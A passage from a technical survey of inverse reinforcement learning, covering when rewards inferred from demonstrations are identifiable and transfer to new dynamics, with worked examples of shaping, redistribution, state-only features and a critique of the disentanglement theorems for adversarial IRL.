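With the old table, the advantage is 0.9 − 1.8Φ(B), so the agent goes to the wrong room once Φ(B) exceeds 0.5. The second row gives the weights a learner returns if it breaks ties with a very small penalty on their squared length. This common rule is enough to send the agent to the wrong room.

With weights (0, 0.9) and the old table, a soft-optimal agent presses each button exactly as often as the demonstrator did before the rewiring, because this reward equals log π(a | s) plus a constant. Whatever the dynamics are, an agent with such a reward never needs to look ahead, so it repeats the demonstrator's action probabilities. Fu and colleagues found in experiments that rewards of this kind encourage the agent to mimic the expert, even where the changed environment requires different behavior.

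### Shaping plus redistribution

Suppose d is an ambiguous direction under the training dynamics P, with potential Φ. Subtracting the shaping term from d·φ on each move leaves a remainder z:

d·φ(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + z(s, a, s')

Because d is ambiguous under P, the average of z over next states is zero for every state and action. Adding z to a reward is therefore S'-redistribution. As Skalse and colleagues define it, two rewards r₁ and r₂ differ by redistribution over next states if

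E[ r₁(s, a, s') | s, a ] = E[ r₂(s, a, s') | s, a ] for every s and a

where the averages are under P. Redistribution can also change the reward in any way on moves that never happen under P, which matters if those moves become possible later.

If the features don't depend on the next state, d·φ is an expected shaping term, and the remainder has an explicit form:

γE_P[ Φ(s') | s, a ] − Φ(s) = [ γΦ(s') − Φ(s) ] + γ[ E_P[ Φ(s') | s, a ] − Φ(s') ]

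The first bracket is an ordinary shaping term, which never affects behaviour. The second averages to zero under P, so it is redistribution. Under new dynamics P', its average becomes

γ( E_P[ Φ(s') | s, a ] − E_P'[ Φ(s') | s, a ] )

The learned reward carries this error into the new environment. In the rewired rooms, with Φ(B) = 1, the agent gets 0.9 for pressing a button that used to lead to B and loses 0.9 for pressing one that used to lead to A.

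A direction is harmless under all dynamics with the same γ exactly when z is zero on every move. If z is zero, the direction is harmless by the shaping theorem. For the converse, suppose that a reward change δ does not affect soft-optimal behaviour in any environment.

1. In some environments, two actions lead to the same next state. The agent would favour one of them if δ depended on the action, so δ can depend only on s and s'.
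2. In other environments, the agent stays in a state x for ever and collects δ(x, x)/(1−γ). Call this total −Φ(x).
3. In others, the agent can either stay in s for ever or move to x and remain there. Both choices must give the same total, so −Φ(s) = δ(s, x) − γΦ(x), which makes δ a shaping term.

A change in reward can be split into shaping and redistribution in at most one way. Skalse and Abate prove that only the zero reward is both, since shaping changes values by −Φ and redistribution doesn't change them.

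Requiring only that two rewards rank all policies in the same order is a slightly weaker condition. In an example from Skalse and Abate, one action in one state has two possible outcomes. One reward is 1 for the first outcome and 0.5 for the second, the other reward swaps these values, and both are 0 everywhere else. Under any dynamics, both rewards rank policies by how often the policies take that action, but shaping and scaling cannot turn one reward into the other.

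When features ignore the next state, the only directions that satisfy z = 0 are constant rewards, because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) varies with s' unless Φ is constant. Every other ambiguous direction changes behaviour in some environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) states the same conclusion as a condition on transfer, that a learner must know the reward r(s, a) up to a constant to work exactly in any set of dynamics that includes all small variations of at least one member.

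A weaker condition is enough for an engineer who has one particular new environment in mind. If F' and D' are the matrices F and D recomputed for that environment, the direction d is harmless there whenever F'd = D'Φ' for some potential Φ', which can differ from the old one.

### Which feature designs transfer

Applied to the common feature designs, the condition gives the following results:

| Features | Does the shaping term survive new dynamics? |
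|---|---|
| The same quantity before and after each move | Yes |
| Progress towards a goal, and the distance left after the move | Yes |
| A cost per step and a bonus for actually finishing | Yes |
| One weight for every state-action pair | Only constants |
| The features of a linear MDP, kept as a fixed table | Only constants |
| Squares and products of state and action | Only constants, unless actions move the state as before |
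| A firm's remaining capital and its investment | Only if capital wears out at the same rate |

Features that depend on the states both before and after a move survive a change of environment because they are computed from whichever next state occurs. They can still contain reward redistribution, as in the sticking door example.

The quadratic costs show how misleading a reward can be after a modest change. With γ = 0.9 and dynamics s' = s + a, the rewards −s² − a² and −(s − 1)² − a² − 18a lead to the same behaviour, and both bring the state to 0. Suppose the agent now has to push a heavier object, which moves only half as far, so that s' = s + 0.5a. The expected shaping term for the potential s becomes

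0.9(s + 0.5a) − s = −0.1s + 0.45a

Under the new dynamics, 18a − 4s is a shaping term, so adding it to a reward does not change behaviour. Adding it to the second reward, −s² + 2s − 18a − a², gives −s² − 2s − a², which equals −(s + 1)² − a² up to a constant. The agent therefore settles around −1, even though the reward's formula has a target of 1. With a lighter object that moves twice as far, it would settle around 0.5. Under the first reward, the agent aims for 0 in every case.

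The engineer could avoid this by using the measured movement s' − s as a feature instead of the push a. The extra terms in the second reward would then be

2s − 18(s' − s) = −20(0.9s' − s)

which is a shaping term however far the object moves.

### How large the error can be

Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change at all, even in a single state, some rewards that fit the same demonstrations have different optimal policies in the new environment, so transfer can fail. Their theorem covers every model of the demonstrator that is unaffected by redistribution, including optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models.

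A second theorem measures the disagreement using a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and never exceeds 1. Whatever policy the learner observes, some pairs of rewards that fit it are at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment.

They illustrate this with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. One can construct two rewards that look identical on this grid:

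| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. Once the floor dries and every move goes straight, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

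Even a tiny change in the dynamics can do this, because the theorem places no limit on the size of the rewards. Suppose the new dynamics move 1% of the probability from one next state to another, and γ is 0.9. The error in the reward is 0.045 if the potentials of the two states differ by 5, and 9 if they differ by 1,000.

Limiting the size of the weights gives some protection against changes in the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward r(s, a) from a bounded class, learned from one expert, can still perform well after a small enough change. This is consistent with the theorems of Skalse and Abate, who allow unlimited redistribution and measure disagreement relative to the size of the rewards. For a linear reward with few features, their worst case arises only if the feature span contains the necessary redistribution, which an engineer can check by computing z.

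Larger changes can cause serious errors even when the rewards are small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a two-state training environment in which the agent's actions do not affect where it goes next. The expert prefers one of the states, but the same reward with its sign reversed explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. In a new environment where the agent can choose to leave the preferred state, the reversed reward encourages it to leave.

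Collecting more demonstrations in the same environment does not remove this kind of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies linear rewards in tasks of fixed length and bounds the loss in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions that matter in the new environment but that no training environment reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

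They also measured the loss in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the table gives its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments for two kinds of training set, each with ten environments:

| Method | Training environments all differ to a similar degree | Some differ much more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward in one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
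| Copy the expert's policy from one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Learn a reward from all ten in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a direct copy of the expert's behaviour, although transfer is a main reason for learning a reward. When the ten environments had the same ambiguous directions, all the methods performed similarly.

### A new discount factor

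A change in the discount factor affects even exact shaping terms. Suppose the demonstrator discounts by γ and the new agent by γ'. Then

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [ γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s) ] + (γ − γ')Φ(s')

The term γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s) is a shaping term for the new discount factor γ', so it does not change the optimal policy. The rest of the original shaping reward, (γ − γ')Φ(s'), rewards the agent for arriving in states of high potential if γ' is lower than γ, and penalizes it for doing so if γ' is higher. If the potential is constant, this remainder does not change the optimal policy either.

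In a three-state example from Skalse and Abate, an agent in s₀ can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. They add γX to the reward for moving from s₀ to s₁ and subtract X from the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂. For an agent that discounts by γ, the two changes cancel, because the later loss of X is worth γX at the start. For an agent that discounts by γ', the route through s₁ changes in value by (γ − γ')X, so a large enough X, positive or negative, can reverse the agent's choice of route. They prove that if the agent's actions can affect the next state, the rewards that fit the demonstrations can again be as far apart as possible.

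In the two rooms, the damage is milder as long as the potential is moderate. The advantage of going to B is γ' times the weight on "in B" plus the weight on "ends in B". If γ' is 0.95, the advantage is 0.95 for the weights (1, 0), 0.90 for (0, 0.9) and 0.70 for (−4, 4.5). All three agents still prefer B, though a soft-optimal agent with the last pair would make more mistakes. The preference reverses only if Φ(B) exceeds 19.

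Econometricians face the same problem when they use an estimated model to predict the effect of a policy. They commonly set the utility of one alternative to zero in every state, which amounts to choosing a potential. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) warns that this assumption "is not innocuous" because it can affect such predictions. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), predictions remain correct if the policy adds a known amount to payoffs, such as a subsidy of a given size, but they can be badly biased if it changes the transition probabilities or the discount factor. The subsidy is safe because it adds the same amount to the true and estimated rewards, which still differ by an expected shaping term under unchanged dynamics.

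### Reading weights as values

If the features reproduce a shaping term on every move and the discount factor stays the same, planning is safe in every environment, but the weights are as ambiguous as before. The weight pairs (1, 0) and (−4, 4.5) on "in B" and "ends in B" produce the same behaviour however the electrician wires the buttons, although the agent seems to like being in B under the first pair and to dislike it under the second.

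Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator's true preferences crucial for understanding the demonstrator, though not for imitating it. Planning successfully in new environments is weak evidence about those preferences, because such a test never reveals an exact shaping term.

The ambiguity also affects conclusions about who is better off. In the two rooms, an optimal agent's value is 9 in A and 10 in B under the original reward, but 9 and 5 under the shaped one. The optimal actions are the same under both rewards, but B is the better starting room under the original and A is better under the shaped one. An economist who used these values to judge a policy that relocates people from A to B would call it a gain under the original reward and a loss under the shaped one. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) argues similarly that welfare estimates in economics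 can depend on an arbitrary choice made to pin down the model. According to the paper, the safest predictions are about directly observable quantities, such as choice probabilities and market shares.

Answers to questions about changing a single value are just as unreliable. Suppose a researcher asks what an agent would do if it stopped caring about being in B, and sets that weight to zero. Agents with weights (1, 0), (0, 0.9) and (−4, 4.5) behave identically before the change. Afterwards, the first is indifferent between the rooms, the second behaves as before, and the third is five times as keen to go to B.

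Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer. In the two rooms, for example, every reward function that fits gives the agent the same gain for ending a step in B, counting both the reward on arrival and the reward at the start of the next step.

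## When state-only features remove the ambiguity

Most shaping terms depend on the action, because different actions lead to different next states. A state-only reward is the same for every action in a given state. If every feature is state-only, the feature span excludes most shaping terms, and in many environments it excludes all of them except constants, depending on how much control the agent has over its next state. We still assume that the process never ends, that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, and that 0 < γ < 1.

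### The requirement on the potential

Suppose two state-only rewards lead to the same policy. Their difference δ(s) is then an expected shaping term for some potential Φ:

δ(s) = γE[ Φ(s') | s, a ] − Φ(s) for every action a

Neither δ(s) nor Φ(s) depends on the action, so the expectation cannot depend on it either:

E[ Φ(s') | s, a ] = E[ Φ(s') | s, b ] for every state s and all actions a and b

Conversely, if the agent's choice of action never affects the average potential one step later, the shaping term is state-only. Constant potentials always meet this requirement, and Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues covers the case where no others do.

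**Corollary 3.** Suppose some state-only reward fits the policy. The policy determines this reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only potentials whose expected next value is the same for every action.

A constant potential only adds a constant to the reward, which proves one direction. For the other, Cao and colleagues show that a varying potential always produces a varying δ. Where Φ is largest, δ is at most −(1−γ) times the maximum of Φ, and where Φ is smallest, δ is at least −(1−γ) times the minimum, which is larger.

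Cao and colleagues also allow γ = 0, but the corollary fails in that case. An agent that ignores the future chooses all actions equally often under any state-only reward, so we can't learn anything about the reward from its policy.

Rolland and colleagues write the condition as a rank test. They subtract the transition matrix of a reference action from that of every other action and stack the differences. With n states, constants are the only remaining potentials exactly when the stacked matrix has rank n − 1. If the rank is lower, an unrestricted state-only reward has n minus the rank independent ambiguous directions, including the constant.

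In the two rooms A and B, subtracting "stay" from "switch" gives the row (−1, 1) for room A and (1, −1) for room B. The matrix with these two rows has rank 1, as required, so a soft-optimal agent's choices reveal how much more it values being in B than in A.

### What the agent cannot influence

A potential that survives the state-only restriction makes the weights ambiguous only if its shaping term also lies in the span of the features. A small feature set may therefore have no ambiguous directions, even where an unrestricted state-only reward has many.

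Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes in the same way regardless of what the agent does. Any potential that depends only on the weather meets the requirement. Any reward that depends only on the weather is also an expected shaping term, because it adds the same expected total to every policy's return. Demonstrations therefore provide no information about the weight on a feature such as "it is raining", though they can reveal the weight on "outdoors in the rain" if the agent can choose to go inside.

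Rolland and colleagues prove that when the environment includes variables the agent can't influence, such as the weather, no number of demonstrators is enough to determine an unrestricted reward, even if the weather behaves differently in each demonstrator's environment. This ambiguity doesn't harm planning as long as the agent still can't influence the weather, but it means the weight on rain is no evidence of whether the agent likes rain.

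An agent can also have delayed control, like the vehicle in the quadratic-cost example, whose next position is p + v and whose action changes only the speed v. The action cannot affect the position until two steps later, so the potential Φ = p survives. With γ = 0.9, its shaping term is

0.9(p + v) − p = −0.1p + 0.9v

If the features include both p and v, this is an ambiguous direction, even though every feature is state-only. Suppose the true reward is −p² − v², so the driver wants to be at rest at position 0. Adding 20 times the shaping term gives −(p + 1)² − (v − 9)², up to a constant. This reward appears to favour position −1 and a speed of 9, but it leads to the same driving. If the engineer knows that the driver has no preferred direction of travel, they can remove the ambiguity by leaving out v and keeping v².

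The problem is common in control. Suppose the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus zero-mean noise. If there are fewer independent controls than state variables, the action cannot affect the expected next value of some weighted sum of the state variables. When every state variable is a feature, this sum gives an ambiguous direction.

### One-step linked states

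In some environments, an engineer can check the requirement without calculating a rank, by looking at which states the agent can reach from each state. Two states are one-step linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, possibly with different actions. Links also chain, so if x is linked to y and y to z, x is linked to z. Fu and colleagues introduced a condition based on these links for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and Cao and colleagues worked out when it is enough.

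**Corollary 4.** Suppose some state-only reward fits the policy. Suppose also that either the dynamics are deterministic or, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states. Then the policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

In the deterministic case, if one action leads from s to x and another leads from s to y, the requirement becomes Φ(x) = Φ(y), which links x and y. Φ must therefore be the same across any group of states connected by a chain of links. If all states are in one group, Φ must be constant everywhere. If there are several groups, Φ can take a different value in each, so an unrestricted state-only reward has one ambiguous direction per group, counting the constant.

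With random dynamics and enough independent actions, each possible next state x has a weighted combination of the actions' transition probabilities that puts all the probability on x. The weights sum to 1, though some may be negative. Every action gives the same expected potential, so this combination does too, and Φ(x) equals that common value. Φ is therefore the same at every possible next state, and the proof continues as before.

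A state that no move leads to has no links, and Kang notes that such states leave part of the potential unconstrained. For example, if an agent leaves its starting state and can never return, extra reward there adds the same amount to every policy's total.

Cao and colleagues also show that if not all states are linked, there are two sets of states, S₀ and S₁, such that the agent is in S₀ at one step exactly when it is in S₁ at the next. S₁ contains at least one state but not all states. Adding c to the reward in S₀ and subtracting c/γ in S₁ then has no effect on behaviour, because the c/γ lost one step later is discounted to exactly c.

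In their three-state loop from the discussion of deadlines, A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. States B and C are linked, but A is linked to neither. Every visit to B leads to A, and the agent can enter A only from B, so if γ is 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward in B and subtracting 1 in A does not change the agent's behavior. Only a long enough known deadline would reveal this direction.

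### A grid with two colours

In a rectangular grid coloured like a chessboard, the agent must move up, down, left or right at every step, and moves off the grid are not available. Each move therefore changes the colour of the agent's cell.

From a white cell, the agent can reach only black cells, so the black cells are linked to one another. The white cells are linked in the same way, but no link joins the two colours. Take the potential that is 1 on black and 0 on white, with γ = 0.9:

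| Current cell | Next cell | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 0.9 · 0 − 1 = −1 |
| White | Black | 0.9 · 1 − 0 = 0.9 |

Adding −1 to the reward on black cells and 0.9 on white cells therefore does not change behaviour, because the total added reward depends only on the colour of the starting cell, not on the route. An agent that starts on white gains 0.9 and then loses 1, which is discounted to 0.9, so each such pair cancels and the total is 0. An agent that starts on black loses 1 in total.

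More generally, every reward that depends only on colour is an expected shaping term, and no other state-only reward is. The colour of the agent's cell alternates at every step, whatever the agent does. Random slips do not remove the ambiguity, as long as a slip still moves the agent to a neighbouring cell of the other colour.

A stay action does help, because an agent's use of it reveals how much the agent values each colour. With the colour term as the only reward, staying once on a white cell before moving on gains 0.9 compared with moving at once, and staying once on a black cell loses 0.9.

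A stay action in a single cell links all the states, because it makes that cell and its neighbours possible next states from the same place. If moves into the outer wall are available and leave the agent where it is, they have the same effect. The choice of features can also remove the ambiguity without any change to the grid:

| Grid and features | Groups of linked states | What behaviour leaves undetermined |
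|---|---|---|
| Every move changes colour, one feature per cell | 2 | Any reward for colour |
| One cell has a stay action, one feature per cell | 1 | A constant |
| Moves into the outer wall leave the agent in place, one feature per cell | 1 | A constant |
| Every move changes colour, one feature per block of 2 by 2 cells | 2 | A constant |

In the last row, each block contains two black and two white cells. No combination of the block features can assign different rewards to the two colours, so the only shaping term in the feature span is the harmless constant.

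State-only features are not enough for safe transfer if the colour direction remains. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step in a black goal cell, and the learner returns this reward plus five times the colour term. The learned reward is −4 in the goal, −5 in other black cells and 4.5 in white cells. On the original grid, both rewards lead to the same behaviour. If the agent later gains a stay action, it should stay in the goal under the true reward, but on any white cell under the learned reward.

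This grid is also a counterexample to a simpler test from *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024). Zhang, Zhou and Zhou average the transition matrices over the expert's actions and subtract the identity matrix. They argue that, as γ approaches 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if the result has rank n − 1. On the two-colour grid, the rank is n − 1 because the agent can get from any cell to any other, yet the reward for colour stays undetermined however close γ is to 1. The test fails here because averaging over actions discards the comparison between actions that Corollary 3 needs.

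Zhang and colleagues then use random matrix theory to show that large, randomly drawn transition matrices almost always pass their test. If at least two actions are drawn independently, these environments would also pass the test of Corollary 3. But grids and vehicles have a regular structure that random draws almost never produce, and the ambiguity comes from that structure.

### When linking is not enough

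Suppose an environment has three states. From each, action a leads to state 2, and action b leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. The agent can reach all three states in one step from the same state, so they are all linked.

The potential Φ = (−1, 0, 1) still gives a shaping term that depends only on the state. The expected next potential is 0 under action a and (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 under action b, so the shaping term is −Φ(s), which adds 1 to the reward in state 1 and subtracts 1 in state 3.

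Corollary 4 doesn't apply here, because each state has three possible next states but only two actions. In the rank test, subtracting action b's transition probabilities from action a's gives the row (−0.5, 1, −0.5) for every state, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

The agent cannot choose between states 1 and 3, so it reveals only how their average compares with state 2. Since both actions have the same consequences everywhere, the soft value of a state is its own reward plus a constant, and

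log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ[ r(2) − (r(1) + r(3))/2 ]

With γ = 0.9, all these rewards lead to the same policy:

| Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Reward in state 3 | Probability of action a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.711 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.711 |
| −5 | 1 | 5 | 0.711 |

The last agent appears to value state 3 most, yet it mostly chooses the action that never leads there, because the same action might take it to state 1.

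Cao and colleagues mention a more extreme case, an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. Behavior is equally uninformative in Kim and colleagues' environment, where every action leads to a uniformly random state.

The three-state example lacks what Kang calls a completeness condition, which requires a potential to be constant if all actions give it the same expected next value. Adding a third action that always leads to state 1 would satisfy the condition. So would letting action b's transition probabilities differ between states. For example, if b leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 from state 1 and 0.5 from the other states, the stacked matrix has rank 2. Each state still has fewer actions than possible next states, so the extra condition in Corollary 4 is sufficient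 but not necessary.

A small difference in the odds satisfies the test but helps little in practice. Suppose the probability from state 1 is 0.51 and the true reward is (0, 1, 0). Adding 1 to the reward in state 1 and subtracting 1 in state 3 now changes the log-odds of the two actions by about 0.02 in state 1, and by less elsewhere. Adding 1 in state 2 changes them by 0.9 in every state. Because information grows with the square of the change in log-odds, estimating the first change as precisely as the second would take thousands of times as much data. To see how strongly errors in the policy and dynamics affect the answer, Cao and colleagues recommend comparing the largest singular value of the equations with the second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because of the constants.

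### What a state-only reward leaves out

State-only features cannot express a reward that depends on the action, such as a penalty for braking hard or using fuel. If the true reward includes such a penalty, the learner has to attribute the penalty's effects to the states.

In the two rooms, suppose the agent earns 1 for each step that starts in B but loses 0.5 whenever it switches rooms. With long demonstrations and "in B" as the only feature, maximum likelihood gives a weight of about 1.53, although the true weight is 1. The agent rarely leaves B, partly to avoid the penalty for switching, and the fitted model attributes this to a stronger preference for B. More data would reduce the variance of the estimate but would not correct this error.

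Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues provides a check for this error.

**Theorem 5.** A state-only reward fits a policy π, which gives every action positive probability, if and only if some function v of the state satisfies

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ( E[ v(s') | s, a ] − E[ v(s') | s, b ] )

for every state s and all actions a and b.

The theorem follows from the paper's formula for the rewards that fit a policy, r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s') | s, a]. The theorem's equation holds exactly when this formula gives the same reward for every action in a given state.

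The right-hand side for switching versus staying is 0.9(v(B) − v(A)) in room A and the negative of this in room B. The two log-odds must therefore sum to zero, so the probabilities of switching in A and in B sum to 1.

| Demonstrator's reward | Switches in A | Switches in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in B | 0.711 | 0.289 | 1.000 |
| 1 in B, −0.5 for switching | 0.652 | 0.164 | 0.816 |

The second policy fails the check, so no state-only reward can explain it. When the probabilities are estimated from data, the sum will rarely be exactly 1, so a researcher has to test whether the difference is larger than sampling error would produce.

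The strength of the check depends on the number of actions. With n states and m actions, the policy gives n(m − 1) independent log-odds. If only constant potentials survive, v can account for n − 1 of them, which leaves n(m − 2) + 1 conditions to test, or 51 for 25 states and four actions. With two actions, there is only one condition for any number of states, so the check could miss many kinds of action cost.

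Passing the check also doesn't prove that the true reward is state-only. An agent that receives a reward of 0.9 for each step that ends in B passes it, because it has the same policy as an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each step that starts in B. The theorem shows only that some state-only reward would produce the same behaviour.

When a policy fails, Cao and colleagues suggest putting the least-squares solution v of the equations into their formula. The resulting reward depends on actions, but in some sense as little as possible. For the agent that dislikes switching, this method recovers the true reward up to a constant, because the penalty for switching is the same in both rooms. If the penalty applied in only one room, the method would not recover the true reward.

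Fu and colleagues report a result that may show a drawback of leaving actions out of the reward. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, their method scored 1,840 when the learned reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. The expert scored 1,811 and random behaviour scored 988. The difference was much smaller on three other tasks, and Fu and colleagues do not explain the poor result on Half-Cheetah.

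An engineer who expects action costs can add features for those costs to the state-only features, without giving every state-action pair its own weight. In the two rooms, adding "switches" to "in B" lets the learner represent the cost, and a soft-optimal agent's behaviour still determines both weights (1 for "in B" and −0.5 for "switches").

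## Disentangled rewards in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learns a reward and a policy together, without knowing the environment's dynamics. Fu and colleagues designed it to separate the reward from any shaping, so that the reward stays useful when the dynamics change. They stated two theorems about when this works. Their argument is sound for state-only rewards when transitions are deterministic, but it has a gap when transitions are random, and the second theorem claims too much.

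### How the method works

AIRL borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Here the real examples are the expert's moves, and the fakes are moves by the learner's own policy π. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert:

D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / ( exp f(s, a, s') + π(a | s) )

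The learner knows π(a | s), so the discriminator only has to learn the score f. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its moves.
2. Adjust f to make D high on the expert's moves and low on the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's moves the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy under this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to f(s, a, s') − log π(a | s). The average of −log π(a | s) over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises the score plus an entropy bonus.

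In the two-room world, the soft-optimal expert switches from room A with probability 0.711. Suppose the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, but the policy still takes each action half the time. Switching then earns log(0.711/0.5) = 0.35 and staying earns log(0.289/0.5) = −0.55, so the policy learns to switch more often. Once it switches with probability 0.711, both rewards are zero.

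An earlier method, GAN-GCL, applied the same idea to whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that its estimates varied too much, so they kept only the contribution of a single step. Kang points out that this substitute is not an exact reduction, because a true classifier of single moves would also need to account for the different ways an agent can arrive at a move. Gleave and Toyer prove that the discriminator's training matches maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in deterministic tasks without discounting, if f is already an advantage function. However, people routinely use AIRL with discounting.

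### Why the ideal score is an advantage

If the discriminator can represent any function, its best output for a move is the expert's frequency of that move divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's frequencies. When the policy matches the expert, this is 1/2 everywhere, and the formula for D gives

f(s, a, s') = log π_E(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)

where π_E is the expert's policy. The right-hand side is the soft version of the advantage.

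This adds no information beyond the expert's choice frequencies, as Kang notes. It is also the reward log π(a | s) from the earlier examples. An agent trained on it copies the expert even in a changed environment, so the reward is not worth transferring, and Fu and colleagues call it heavily entangled.

### Splitting the score

To extract a better reward, AIRL builds the score from two functions of the state:

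f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The learner keeps g as the reward. The rest is a shaping term with potential h. If the true reward r(s) is state-only and every action has a certain outcome, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV_soft(s') − V_soft(s), so g = r and h = V_soft fit exactly. In the two rooms, where the soft values are 12.41 in A and 13.41 in B, the split looks like this:

| Move | g(s) | γh(s') − h(s) | Score f | exp f |
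|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −1.24 | −1.24 | 0.289 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.711 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1.34 | −0.34 | 0.711 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | −2.24 | −1.24 | 0.289 |

The last column recovers the expert's action probabilities.

A linear reward fits this scheme directly, with g(s) = w·ψ(s) for a list ψ of state-only features. Fu and colleagues used exactly this in their robot experiments, with a linear g and a small neural network for h. Suppose the weights change by d and the function h changes by Δ. The score stays the same on every move if

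d·ψ(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s')

which makes d·ψ the shaping term for the potential −Δ. So if h is flexible enough and moves are deterministic, AIRL leaves the weights ambiguous in the same directions as the rank test on ψ. The function h gives unwanted shaping somewhere to go, but it cannot keep shaping out of g if the features can express it. On the two-colour grid with one feature per cell, g can contain any multiple of the colour term while h compensates.

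### When the learned reward can depend on actions

If g can be any function of state and action, every shaping direction returns. With deterministic moves, take any potential Φ and set

g(s, a) = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), h(s) = V_soft(s) − Φ(s)

The two Φ terms cancel in the score, so the discriminator gives the same output for every choice of Φ. For example, g is the true reward when Φ = 0, while h is zero and g is log π(a | s) when Φ = V_soft. The training objective does not favour either solution, so what the learner returns depends on the starting values and the details of training.

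Whether the weights can be determined depends on the feature span, so not every action feature causes a problem. With the features "in B" and "switches" from the previous section, the ideal score still determines both weights, even though g depends on the action. The restriction to state-only rewards protects a learner with a very flexible g.

### The definition and the two theorems

**Definition 5.1.** A reward r'(s, a, s') is disentangled with respect to a true reward r(s, a, s') and a set of dynamics if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set.

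"Optimal" here means soft-optimal. The definition does not tolerate slightly worse policies, and Fu and colleagues left a version that does to later work. Whether a reward is disentangled depends heavily on the chosen set of dynamics. For example, the reward log π(a | s) is disentangled if the set contains only the training dynamics.

**Theorem 5.1.** Suppose the true reward r(s) is state-only and all states are one-step linked under the training dynamics. If a state-only reward r'(s) produces the same optimal policy under those dynamics, then r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

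**Theorem 5.2.** If a reward r'(s, a, s') is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, then it depends only on the state.

The argument for Theorem 5.2 uses an environment with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both states lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. An alternative reward gives these values one step earlier, with 1 for taking a in S, −1 for taking b, and 0 in A and B. Without discounting, the agent chooses a under both rewards. If a and b then swap destinations, an agent following the alternative reward still chooses a and repeatedly ends up in B.

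This shows the danger of rewarding actions, but Theorem 5.2 also rules out rewards that depend on the next state, and it is wrong about those. Suppose the alternative reward is 1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B. After the swap, the agent correctly chooses b. More generally, by the shaping theorem, r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has the same optimal policy as r(s) under all dynamics, and this reward is usually not state-only. The conclusion of Theorem 5.2 does hold for learned rewards of the form r'(s, a) when the true reward is state-only, because the two can then differ only by a constant.

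In the ideal deterministic case, the complete score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) would therefore transfer as well as g does, provided that the program evaluates h on the state the agent actually reaches and the discount factor stays the same.

### Where the proof of Theorem 5.1 needs certainty

The proof has five steps, written here with the potential Φ:

1. The two rewards produce the same policy, so their soft Q-functions differ by a function of the state: Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).
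2. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s') | s, a] − Φ(s) for every action a.
3. Neither r'(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so E[Φ(s') | s, a] must be the same for every action.
4. Therefore all possible next states of s have the same potential.
5. Links between states carry this equality through the whole environment. Φ is then constant, and r' equals r plus a constant.

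Step 4 follows from step 3 if transitions are deterministic. If they are random, step 3 establishes only that the averages agree, and the earlier three-state example, with potentials −1, 0 and 1, shows that this is not enough.

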